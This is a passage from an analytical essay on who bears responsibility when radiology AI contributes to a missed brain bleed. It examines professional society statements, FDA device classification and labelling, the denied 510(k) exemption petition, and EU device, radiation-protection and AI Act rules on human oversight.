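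The word "place" also does not quite fit, because radiologists wrote much of these texts through their own societies, whereas Elish's reactor operators and pilots did not write the rules that left them exposed. Brady, who co-wrote both statements, and Neri acknowledge that radiologists have a vested interest in not becoming redundant and may feel driven to protect their relevance. They write that the public needs protection from this self-interest as well as from "robot-only radiology". Requiring a radiologist to have the final say is one way to ensure that hospitals keep employing radiologists.

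This weakens the view that others impose responsibility on a powerless operator, at least for the profession as a whole. It weakens that view less for individual radiologists, because the people who negotiate joint statements are often senior academics, while the person who bears the consequences may be a junior radiologist alone on a night shift who had no say in them.

### The American College of Radiology's practice parameter

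The most direct sentence on responsibility is in a later guideline on AI that ACR wrote with SIIM and calls a practice parameter. ACR (2025) released a draft for its members to review in August 2025, and ACR (2026) announced that its council had approved the final guideline at the 2026 annual meeting. In the version sent to the council for a vote, the sentence makes both the practice and its "qualified end-users", meaning the physicians who use the AI, ultimately responsible and liable for care in which AI plays a part, and does not mention developers.

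In an earlier draft, ACR limited the responsibility to care that the physicians themselves gave under the practice's oversight. The change of wording could matter in variant (c). The earlier sentence arguably did not cover the four-hour delay, because the radiologist's own care consisted of reading the scan, which was done correctly. The later sentence covers care given when AI is in use, which seems to include a queue sorted by triage software. The practice would be the natural party to answer for the queue, but the sentence names practice and physician together and does not divide the responsibility between them.

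The College goes further than the joint statements by accepting liability as well as responsibility, but it fits premise 1 less well because it names the practice alongside the radiologist. It also assigns most of the duties to the practice, which should test and monitor its AI tools, set up a governance group, keep an inventory, and decide in advance who has the authority to take a tool offline. The governance group is responsible for making sure that physicians use the tools properly.

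The practice should also log when physicians accept, reject or override the software. In variant (a), the log would include the mark that the radiologist wrongly dismissed and the many false marks that the radiologist had rightly dismissed over the preceding year. Colleagues reviewing the case ought to see those false marks before deciding how careless the dismissal was.

The College asks less of developers. It says they should give clear instructions, document each version and warn customers before an update. It encourages them to disclose how the software performs in different groups of patients and how certain its results are. The language is probably mild because the College wrote the guideline for the people who install and use AI in imaging, and it can't oblige a software company to do anything. Leaving developers out of the liability sentence is therefore weak evidence that the College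 thinks they should not be liable. Still, a reader who sees only that sentence would not learn that a patient might have a claim against the developer.

In a disclaimer attached to all its practice parameters, the College says that they are educational and do not set a legal standard of care, and it cautions against using them in lawsuits over a physician's decisions. Judges need not follow that advice. The College's own footnote cites a concurring opinion in a 2003 Arizona appeal that published professional standards are useful for determining what a doctor owed a patient. A patient's lawyer might try to use the College's sentence to show that radiologists themselves accept liability for care involving AI, although the defence could easily answer by citing the disclaimer.

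The College defines a qualified end-user as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI and who has the training to judge whether its output is valid. The definition draws on model legislation that the College drafted in 2024, so it evidently hopes to see the rule in statute. The reasoning is attractive because someone who could read the head CT unaided has at least a chance of noticing that the software is wrong, while someone who depends on the software has almost none.

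This partly answers premise 2, but it addresses only competence. A fully qualified radiologist with forty scans waiting at two in the morning may not have time to use that competence. The requirement also reserves the work for the College's own members, or for physicians with equivalent training, which is the kind of overlap between safety and self-interest that Brady and Neri warned about.

The College's practice parameter recommends against sending out or permanently storing an AI result unless a qualified physician has worked it into the report. Variant (d) would go against this recommendation. Later, in December 2026, the College opened an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026).

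### A gap the College wants government to fill

The College sounded less certain in February 2026, when it responded to the US health department's request for comment on AI that falls outside the rules for medical devices, such as some functions in electronic record systems. ACR (2026) said it was unclear who is responsible when such software makes an error. No established standard divides the work of handling updates, logging data and responding to incidents among the department, the developer, the platform and the clinic. The College asked for federal standards or recommendations on sharing those responsibilities.

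This is hard to reconcile with the practice parameter, which also covers AI outside the device rules and makes the practice and the physician liable when they use it. The two may be compatible if the physician and practice always owe the patient proper care, and the dispute is about what developers and others owe in addition. The College's view would then be close to that of the joint statements. Users are certainly responsible, and others should be too, but nobody has settled how.

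In the same letter, the College told the department that radiologists often spend extra time reviewing and validating AI results, and that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, does not properly pay for that work. The argument is probably sound, because if society wants radiologists to catch the software's mistakes, someone has to pay for their time. But it also means that checking, though a burden, is work the College wants its members to keep and bill for.

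### Australasia and the medical licensing boards

RANZCR has published position statements on autonomous AI and generative AI. In AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*, the college's president, John Slavotinek, asks members to supervise these tools closely. Slavotinek, who also co-authored the 2024 joint statement, argues that doctors are still responsible for making sure AI tools remain safe in use and are monitored continuously.

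Taken literally, that makes doctors responsible for the condition of the tool, in addition to having final responsibility for a report. This is a reasonable demand on the profession, or on the radiologists who run a department, but it would be unfair to whoever is reading scans on a given night, because that person can hardly detect a drop in accuracy from one scan at a time.

Professional societies can only advise their members, but state medical boards in the United States can take away a physician's licence. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents these boards, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a report on medicine in general. FSMB's ethics committee drafted the policy, and delegates from each of the country's 70 state medical and osteopathic boards make up the body that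 adopted it (FSMB, 2024). The report does not bind those boards, but as JD Supra points out, they have authority over physicians who use AI, so the report gives some idea of how they may judge a complaint.

Law360 quotes the federation as calling failure to apply human judgement to any AI output a violation of a physician's professional duties. This is a duty to exercise judgement, not to be right. The radiologist in variant (a) was wrong to dismiss the mark but did exercise judgement. In variant (b), a radiologist who went through the slices properly after seeing the clean result has met the duty, even if they missed a faint bleed. If they only glanced at the result and signed, they have not met it and would have little ground for complaint if the board took action.

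On this interpretation, the federation's rule is fairer than the crumple zone charge suggests, because it condemns radiologists for something within their control. Its weakness is that a board may struggle to tell the two radiologists in (b) apart, since both signed a normal report on a scan that contained a bleed. Reading times might help, but a quick reading can be an expert one, and a board that knows the outcome may be inclined to infer carelessness from it.

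The boards focus on doctors because they license doctors. Their federation would have no reason to set out a software company's duties, so we can infer little from its emphasis on the doctor about how it would divide the blame for a shared error. But the arrangement does expose the radiologist to a personal risk that the developer doesn't face. After a missed bleed, a board can investigate the radiologist and, in a serious case, end their career. The engineers who chose the detector's threshold need no comparable licence. The closest thing the developer has to a licensing board is the device regulator, whose main power is over the product.

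## How FDA classification and labels keep imaging AI an aid to the reader

Radiology societies advise physicians and state boards license them, but the FDA decides whether a company may sell an imaging product in the United States, and for what use. Almost all imaging AI is sold there as an aid to a physician. This is partly the FDA's doing and partly the companies', because each company drafts the statement that limits how its product may be used.

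### From a company's claim to a binding label

A company that wants to sell the hypothetical bleed detector would start by writing a statement of intended use, for instance that the software marks suspected bleeding on adult head CTs to assist a radiologist. The part that names the condition and the patients is called the indications for use.

This wording largely determines which rules apply. As FDA (2025) explains in a notice about radiology software, the law sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices are subject only to general rules. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which for imaging software are mostly specific tests and warnings. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

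This imaging software is in class II. The company normally sends the FDA a premarket notification, called a 510(k), to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. It may not sell the product until the FDA agrees. The FDA limits its finding of equivalence in clearance letters to "the indications for use stated in the enclosure". The enclosure is a form containing the company's own statement of those indications, which the FDA has reviewed. The company repeats this statement in the labelling, which includes the software's instructions.

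If the company wanted to sell the detector as a tool that signs off normal head CTs, its existing clearance would not cover that use. A major change in intended use requires a new notification, as the FDA reminded one manufacturer in a 2026 letter. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness also requires one, unless the company described the change in a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has already cleared.

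The new notification would also need a predicate, and a product that assists a radiologist is a poor predicate for one that works alone. The company would probably have to ask the FDA to recognise a new type of device. Triage software began that way, with an FDA order classifying the first such product in February 2018. FDA (2020) then added the type to the federal regulations.

### What each type of software may show

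Five of the regulations cover most of the software a radiologist is likely to encounter. The table summarises their definitions in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Section of 21 CFR | Type | What the software may show | Limit in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 892.2050 | Image management and processing | Enhanced images, outlines of structures, 3D views, measurements | A trained practitioner interprets the images |
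| 892.2060 | Diagnosis aid for suspected cancer | Information about how suspicious a lesion looks | The clinical user makes the decisions about diagnosis and patient management |
| 892.2070 | Detection aid | Marks on parts of an image that may be abnormal | No replacing a qualified radiologist's review, no triage, no recommended diagnosis |
| 892.2080 | Triage | A notice that an urgent scan is ready for review | No marks on the image, no removing scans from the queue; usual care remains the default |
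| 892.2090 | Combined detection and diagnosis | Whether a finding is present, where it is and what it looks like | No replacing a clinician's complete review or clinical judgement |

Only the definition of detection aids mentions the radiologist. Such a device is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". The definition of combined software preserves review by a "clinician", who could be an emergency doctor looking at a wrist X-ray. The other three definitions also keep a person involved, but less directly, by assuming that someone interprets the image, makes the decision or continues usual care.

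These limits therefore come from the regulation as well as from cautious company lawyers. A company can't delete the sentence about the radiologist and still have a detection aid under section 892.2070. But it does choose which type of device to build, and it has reason to prefer a type with many predicates. Carey, writing for AuntMinnie, counts at least 255 radiology AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2025 (*FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*).

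Two products can run nearly the same algorithm and still be different devices. If the company sells its bleed detector for triage, the software may use its findings only to send an alert or reorder the worklist. The FDA's definition of the triage product code excludes software that provides any other information from its image analysis. If the company sells it as combined detection and diagnosis software, it may outline the bleed. In variant (a), the radiologist dismissed a mark, so the software must have been a type that can make marks. With a triage product, the scan would have moved up the list, and the radiologist would have had to find the blood.

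*Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved several detection aids from class III, the FDA's strictest device class, to class II: those for breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays, and tooth decay.

### What the FDA asks companies to test

The special controls for the diagnosis aid, the detection aid and the combined software require evidence that readers perform better with the device than without it. This is a sensible test because software that is accurate alone may still distract the person using it. The company must usually also report how the software performs alone. The labelling must describe when the software may fail, such as with poor image quality or certain groups of patients.

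The regulation requires improvement in testing, when readers follow the instructions for use. For combined software, the test readers must resemble the intended users in training, certification and years of experience. The regulation sets no requirements for workload or time of day, so a study could satisfy it with rested radiologists reading at a comfortable pace. Its results might then poorly predict how radiologists perform at night with many scans waiting.

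For triage software, the company must instead show effective triage, and the regulation gives a shorter time to review for prioritised scans as an example of a suitable measure. It does not expressly require a figure for how much longer the other scans wait, although a company might cover this in its hazard analysis. That figure is the relevant one in variant (c), where triage software left the woman's scan in the queue for four hours.

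### The limiting words on real products

In August 2021, the FDA cleared Infervision's InferRead CT Stroke.AI, triage software for bleeding inside the skull. According to its indications, as reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the software is not intended for diagnosis and "does not remove cases from queue", so scans it does not flag stay in line for the usual reading.

An unflagged scan can still be delayed, even when the software removes nothing from the queue and the radiologist reads every scan properly. Suppose the woman's scan is next in line when three flagged scans arrive, and each takes ten minutes to read. She waits an extra half hour, and on the illustrative figures from earlier, about two of the three flags would be false alarms. Calling usual care the default for all scans makes the most sense where there are enough radiologists to read flagged scans without delaying the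 others, which one person on a night shift can't do.

qXR-Detect highlights suspicious regions on adult chest X-rays and sorts them into six categories, such as lung or bone. Its indications, reproduced by Innolitics, describe it as "an adjunct tool" and state that users "must not use the qXR-Detect generated output as the primary interpretation". According to Innolitics, the documents for a similar product, DeepTek CXR Analyzer, advise radiologists to look at the annotated images alongside the unannotated originals before making a final decision.

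Instructions like these cover what a radiologist looks at and does. The radiologist in variant (b), where the software marked nothing, could have followed them exactly and still have been influenced by the absence of marks. If the product was triage software, the radiologist was also reassured by the lack of an alert. It is hard to see how anyone could avoid noticing that lack, though no company had clearance to offer it as information about the patient.

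Some triage documents go further and use the word "responsible". In Innolitics' *Hyper Insight*, a summary of another product for bleeding inside the skull, the specialist who gets the alert "is responsible for reading the image in a diagnostic viewer". According to Innolitics, clinicians notified by a version of Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage that looks for clots in the lung arteries are likewise responsible for viewing the full images. These are probably the closest that American device documents come to premise 1, that official positions place final responsibility on the radiologist. But both documents limit the responsibility to reading the scan after receiving an alert. Neither makes anyone responsible for scans the software failed to flag or for the software's accuracy.

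### Why a label does not decide who is liable

The FDA regulates devices and the companies that sell them, not the practice of medicine. Section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the statute behind all these rules, keeps the Act from limiting a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a genuine relationship with a patient. Doctors routinely use drugs and devices outside their labelled indications.

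An adjunctive label therefore restricts the company much more than it does the radiologist. If the company advertised its triage software as a way to skip reading unflagged head CTs, it would be selling the product for a use the FDA never cleared. If a hospital decided on its own to skip reading those scans, the FDA would generally have no case against the doctors there, but the state medical board or an injured patient might.

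The label doesn't assign liability by itself. The FDA evaluates whether a product is safe and effective for its stated use, and a clearance contains no finding about who should pay if the product contributes to an injury. A court may give the label some weight as evidence, but how much depends on liability law. The phrase "adjunct tool" therefore doesn't prove that the FDA has made radiologists liable for the software's errors.

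A stronger criticism is that the wording helps the company even though it doesn't assign responsibility to anyone. After a miss, the company can point out that it told users never to rely on the output, that it disclosed the software's weaknesses, and that the FDA reviewed all of this. Elish's point about the certified autopilot applies here too, since the label can help the developer's defence even if the FDA didn't intend to protect anyone.

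### Why imaging AI cannot use the decision-support exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted certain medical decision-support software from device regulation by removing it from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must support or advise health professionals, and they must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely mainly on it.

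A program might qualify for the exemption if it applies a published guideline to an older patient who has fallen and takes blood thinners, shows the rule and suggests a head CT. The bleed detector can't qualify, because the exemption excludes software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image. The exclusion would apply even if every result came with a perfect explanation and the radiologist checked it. One plausible reason is that a doctor can compare a guideline with the patient's record in a minute, but can't follow the steps behind a score calculated from thousands of pixels in the same way.

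This matters for premise 4, that the parties with more control have a shield. Some other medical software falls outside the FDA's authority partly because a doctor can check its reasoning. A developer of image-analysis software gets no such benefit from the radiologist and must also satisfy the FDA.

The boundary is less clear for software that helps write reports. A program that only tidies up the radiologist's dictation may well fall outside device regulation because it does not analyse an image, unlike one that drafts findings from the scan itself. Makers of products that do both will presumably have to separate the functions or submit to review.

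### A device that works without a physician reading the image

American law allows a device to give a result without a physician reviewing the image. In 2018 the FDA authorised one such device, IDx-DR, which is software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A clinic can use it with no eye specialist present. According to Innolitics' published copy of a 2021 clearance, the software is designed for use with one particular camera to "automatically detect" more than mild damage in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of it.

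21 CFR 886.1100 defines this type of device as prescription software that evaluates eye images "for diagnostic screening to identify retinal diseases or conditions" (eCFR). The definition has no counterpart to the sentence protecting the radiologist's review. Whether a physician must look at the image depends on the definition of the device type and the indications for the particular product, not on the class, since retinal software and the radiology aids are both in class II. FDA's *TPLC*, a database that follows devices through their time on the market, lists cleared products from AEYE Health, Digital Diagnostics and Eyenuk in the same category as IDx-DR.

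Autonomous radiology would need more than the right FDA classification and label. The retinal software checks a narrow group of patients for one condition, and those who test positive are referred to a specialist for an eye examination. Many of these patients might otherwise have had no eye examination that year, so the software often does not replace an expert reader. A radiologist would normally read a head CT taken after a fall, which can show a bleed, a fracture, a tumour or an old stroke. An autonomous product that checked only for bleeding would leave the rest of the scan unread, and a patient with a false negative could be sent home with nobody due to check the scan.

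Still, the example shows that American device law does not require a physician to read every medical image. The FDA and the companies have kept radiology AI in an assisting role through the types of device they have created so far, but they could create other types.

### Draft reports and foundation models in 2026

By early December 2026, the FDA had apparently not authorised any product that reads radiology images autonomously or drafts a report from them. A refusal would be harder to find than an authorisation, because the agency's public databases mainly list products it has authorised.

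However, companies are moving towards software that drafts reports. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had given a Breakthrough designation to First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Harrison.ai's drafting software received the same designation in November.

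Breakthrough designation is a weak predictor of clearance. Only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, although Harrison.ai has obtained clearance for two of its four Breakthrough devices. The company also reports an internal test on 14 kinds of finding, in which its drafts contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. That would be a real benefit, but a radiologist deciding how far to trust a draft would also want to know how often it leaves out something they would have caught or adds something that isn't there.

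Newer technology doesn't necessarily give software a larger role. In September 2026 DeepHealth announced clearance for chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The FDA cleared the software as a detection aid, which finds and locates suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The model might be able to do much more, but the company can sell the software only for the uses the clearance covers.

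### A petition to skip premarket review

In October 2025, Harrison.ai also petitioned the FDA to exempt the four types of radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from premarket notification. To qualify for the exemption for triage software, a manufacturer would need an earlier clearance for triage software. For the other three types, an earlier clearance for any one of the three would be enough. The manufacturer would also need plans for monitoring the product after sale, informing users and training them.

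If the FDA had not responded within 180 days, the petition would have counted as granted. The agency denied it on April 1, 2026, about three weeks before the deadline. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026) reports that the agency had received more than 45 comments, and according to Carey most opposed the idea. RSNA objected that companies could bring entirely new products, including ones with novel designs, into clinics without review. AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition* reports that the American College of Radiology instead listed conditions for any exemption, including fewer eligible manufacturers and devices, clinically qualified users and more transparency.

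One of the FDA's reasons was that a company's success with one product is poor evidence about its next. The agency had looked at every notification it cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put each one on hold at some point, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from companies that already had a similar product on the market.

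When the FDA considers an exemption, it also asks whether users could readily detect a change in the device before it harmed anyone. The petition argued that licensed radiologists could, by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA disagreed. Carey reports that for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the reader, the software and the true state of disease agree until after a misdiagnosis. The agency's example was screening mammography, where a physician often cannot tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy.

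The example doesn't fully apply to the bleed detector, because a radiologist can often confirm a bleed by looking at the scan. But the general point still holds, because a drop in the software's accuracy seldom shows in a single scan. The FDA's position is also more consistent than it may look, because the agency wants to test the software first and have a radiologist review each image, and it does not accept one as a substitute for the other.

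The petition gives evidence both for and against the charge that the radiologist serves as a "moral crumple zone" or "liability sink". A developer cited the radiologist's presence to argue for lighter oversight of its own products, which is the behaviour that critics describe, but the regulator rejected the argument.

### The consultation on generative AI

The FDA is still considering how to regulate generative AI, including software that writes reports. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The agency stresses on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a change of policy. The law firm Covington notes in its summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026),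 that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance followed years later.

The discussion paper grades risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. An autonomous reader of head CTs would score high on both. A draft report is harder to place. It is nominally only text for a radiologist to edit, but it proposes the whole conclusion, and a busy reader might change very little. If the FDA counted every draft as mere information because a radiologist signs it, drafts would get a lower risk rating without necessarily being safer. Covington points out that the agency has not yet explained how positions on these two scales would correspond to the three device classes, or how much evidence each would require.

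Generative AI is also hard to test. Testers usually try software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the FDA acknowledges that for generative AI the range of both may be too large for this to be practical, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). A tester can count a bleed detector's mistakes because it either marks a scan or doesn't, but a drafted report can have wrong findings, the wrong emphasis or a missing "no".

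The agency therefore asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for strong monitoring afterwards. That could work if someone does the monitoring, but most respondents to the European Society of Radiology's survey did not regularly check the accuracy of the AI they already had. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Radiologists would be worst off with less testing before sale and weak monitoring afterwards, because the person approving the draft would then be the main check left.

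## What European law requires of the physician who uses imaging AI

European device law has no equivalent of the American definition that protects a radiologist's review of the scan. It mostly doesn't presuppose a physician, though people often claim it does. If a scan in the EU needs a human reader, the requirement comes from the manufacturer's own description of its product, from radiation-protection law, or from a member state's rules on medical practice. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will add duties about human oversight, but they fall on companies and hospitals and do not yet apply to medical devices.

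### The Medical Device Regulation

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. The manufacturer declares that its device meets the requirements and puts the CE mark on it. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation designated by a member state, called a notified body, must check the evidence first. No central agency clears each product as the FDA does.

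Article 2 defines a device's "intended purpose" as the use that the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in its clinical evaluation and in its sales material. If a company instructs radiologists to read every scan but promises in its brochure that they can skip the unflagged ones, it has arguably given its device both purposes and needs evidence for both.

The same article defines a user as "any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device". An annex requires the instructions to name the intended users, where appropriate, and any special training or qualifications they need. These provisions do not require the user of diagnostic software to be a physician. If the manufacturer of the invented bleed detector writes that its software supports a radiologist who reads every head CT, a hospital that stops reading the unflagged scans is using the device outside its intended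 purpose, and an injured patient's lawyer would certainly raise this. But the manufacturer chose that condition, and a competitor could leave it out if it had evidence that its own software was safe without a radiologist.

The risk classes don't place any requirement on the physician either. Rule 11, which Lexaris reproduces, puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The software moves to class IIb if such a decision could seriously damage someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule would put the bleed detector in class III, because a patient sent home with an undetected bleed may die.

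The manufacturer might answer that a radiologist also reads the scan, so the software has less influence on the decision. European Commission guidance on classifying software gives this argument some support, since classification depends on how much the information contributes to the decision as well as how ill the patient is. Companies may therefore gain from stating in the intended purpose that a physician is involved, but they can choose not to.

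The regulation also treats some human errors as problems with the device. Its definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features" and inadequate information from the manufacturer. Suppose the detector showed a large green tick on every unflagged scan, and this led radiologists to scroll through the slices faster. A miss like the one in variant (b), where neither the software nor the radiologist found the bleed, could then count as an incident even though the software had performed at its stated accuracy. This helps prevent a moral crumple zone by directing attention from the operator's mistake to the design that contributed to it, but only if someone notices the pattern and reports it.

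Under Article 1, the regulation does not affect the EU's radiation-protection directive or national law on how a country organises medical care, including any rule that only certain health professionals may use certain devices. A CE mark therefore lets a company sell its product across the EU, but it does not entitle every hospital there to use the product without a physician.

### Clinical responsibility in the radiation-protection directive

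The best legal support for requiring a human reader is Article 57 of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013), which is not about AI. It requires member states to ensure that every medical exposure to radiation takes place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner. The practitioner can be a doctor, dentist or other health professional whom national rules entitle to take that responsibility, and so need not be a radiologist or even a physician.

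The European Union's directive (2014) defines clinical responsibility as responsibility for individual medical exposures. This includes justification, which means deciding that the examination is worth the radiation, and optimisation, which means keeping the dose as low as the purpose allows. It also includes "clinical evaluation of the outcome". The outcome of a diagnostic exposure is chiefly an image, so evaluating it must mean interpreting the image, which makes the practitioner responsible for the reading as well as the dose.

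The directive is less clear about whether a practitioner has to read the images personally, though two features of the text suggest so. First, the responsibility applies to individual exposures, and a hospital that approved software once for a whole year of X-rays would not obviously have evaluated each one. Second, the directive allows practitioners to delegate the "practical aspects" of a procedure, such as image processing, to people entitled to perform them. Those aspects do not include clinical evaluation, and the provision covers delegation to people, not software.

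On the other hand, a physician can be responsible for a task without doing it, as when a senior radiologist is responsible for a scan that a trainee read. The directive exists to protect people from radiation, and it presumably requires an evaluation so that nobody receives a dose without benefit. A reliable automated report might serve that purpose.

The stricter reading seems to fit the wording better, but the directive is addressed to member states, so a hospital has to look at the national law that implements it. The choice of reading makes a large difference in variant (d), where an autonomous system issued the report and no radiologist opened the scan. The hospital could not lawfully have run its head CTs that way under the stricter reading, whereas the looser one would allow it and leave some practitioner clinically responsible for a scan that nobody had read. That would protect the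 patient less and put the practitioner in the position that critics of the crumple zone describe.

The directive covers only ionising radiation, so it applies to X-rays and CT but not to MRI or ultrasound. If the woman's doctors had used MRI to look for the bleed, Article 57 would not have applied, although missing the bleed would have harmed her just as much. Article 57 is therefore hard to read as a general European principle of physician review.

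For X-rays and CT, the directive still comes closest of any EU law to premise 1, that official positions place final responsibility on the radiologist. It requires a health professional to ensure that someone evaluates the image, but it does not make that professional liable for the software's errors. It leaves compensation to other laws.

### What the AI Act gives providers and hospitals to do

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts diagnostic software in class IIa or above, which requires this assessment, so nearly all imaging AI is high-risk. The Act assigns most duties to the provider, here the developer, and to the deployer, usually the hospital.

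Article 14 deals with human oversight and is mainly a rule about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who have that job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
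- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Some of these abilities help with the missed bleed more than others. In variant (a), the radiologist was able to disregard the output and wrongly dismissed a correct mark. In variant (b), there was no mark to override, so the only relevant ability is awareness of automation bias, and whether that awareness improves reading is an empirical question. In variant (c), the triage software left the scan in a queue for four hours. A stop button would have helped only someone who already knew that the software was missing bleeds, and that person would more likely be monitoring results during the day than reading scans at two in the morning.

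Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons". It doesn't mention physicians, and it doesn't require anyone to confirm each result, such as a scan that the software classifies as normal, before it takes effect. The omission looks deliberate, because the same article has such a rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must generally verify the match before anyone acts on it.

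Article 26 requires the hospital, as deployer, to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Society of Radiology's survey suggests that many hospitals would need to do more to meet these requirements.

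The most useful words in Article 26 for a radiologist are "authority" and "support". A hospital that assigned one person to oversee the bleed detector and gave the same person forty scans to read that night would have trouble arguing that it had provided the necessary support. A radiologist who is not allowed to change the order of the worklist has no real authority over triage software. But Article 26 sets no number of scans per shift or minutes per scan, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. Until a regulator or a court defines these words more precisely, a hospital could probably satisfy them on paper with a training course and a named supervisor.

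These duties fall on the provider and the hospital, not on the individual radiologist the hospital employs. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the hospital to staff it. Both are supposed to equip the radiologist for that role. However, a radiologist who runs a practice and buys the software for it is the deployer and has all the deployer's duties.

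This makes the AI Act poor evidence for premise 1. It also weakens premise 4, that parties with more control are shielded, because the Act would give a regulator grounds to act against the developer or the hospital even when a radiologist signed the report. The Act could still make it easier to blame the radiologist, because a hospital that complies by assigning oversight to a named person also creates a document showing who was supposed to catch the error. The Act itself provides for fines, while compensation depends on national law and on the new Product Liability Directive, which extends to software.

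### When these duties start, and whether they will last

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind the makers or users of medical devices. They were originally due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date to 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

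Many products will remain exempt even after that date. The new duties apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, and one unit lawfully sold or put into service in time exempts all later units of the same type and model. A company that sold its first bleed detector in June 2028 could keep selling the unchanged model for years without meeting Article 14. Because the exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers, hospitals using that model would not have to meet the Article 26 duties either.

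Systems intended for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which may apply to some public hospitals, depending on whether they count as authorities. Completely retraining a model would probably be a significant change, while a small adjustment to its threshold might not be. Companies therefore have some reason to settle a design before August 2028 and then leave it unchanged, even though the software's accuracy can fall when a hospital upgrades its scanners.

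A weaker duty already applies. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has covered the "AI literacy" of providers' and deployers' staff. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. As amended, it requires them to take measures to support its development, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital that installs a bleed detector today should therefore train its radiologists to use it, but the Act does not require the hospital to check that the training worked.

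Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws that determine which devices and machines count as high-risk. After months of argument, the amendment left medical devices in Section A, where the Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B, where almost none of the Act's requirements apply directly and the product law is supposed to incorporate equivalent ones later.

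In March 2026, two European Parliament committees were considering compromise amendments that would have moved medical devices as well. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that the devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give the label meaning. Industry wanted a single set of rules. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, reports that Parliament supported full integration into device law, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both laws in parallel and prevailed.

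Under the amendment, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 it will limit where a product law already gives at least equivalent protection. This range includes Article 14 but not Article 26. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use, but it does not expressly address overriding an algorithm or automation bias, so the Commission would probably find it hard to show equivalence for Article 14 as a whole.

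A bigger change could come from revising the device regulation. The Commission proposed the revision on 16 December 2025, and the text, published by the Council of the EU, would also amend Annex I of the AI Act. The Council's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), links the proposal to the Commission's competitiveness programme. According to *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies warned in September 2026 that the revision could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Some TÜV companies earn money by certifying devices, so they are not neutral, but their warning matches the proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament will vote on the revision in December. The Council must also agree before the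 law can change.

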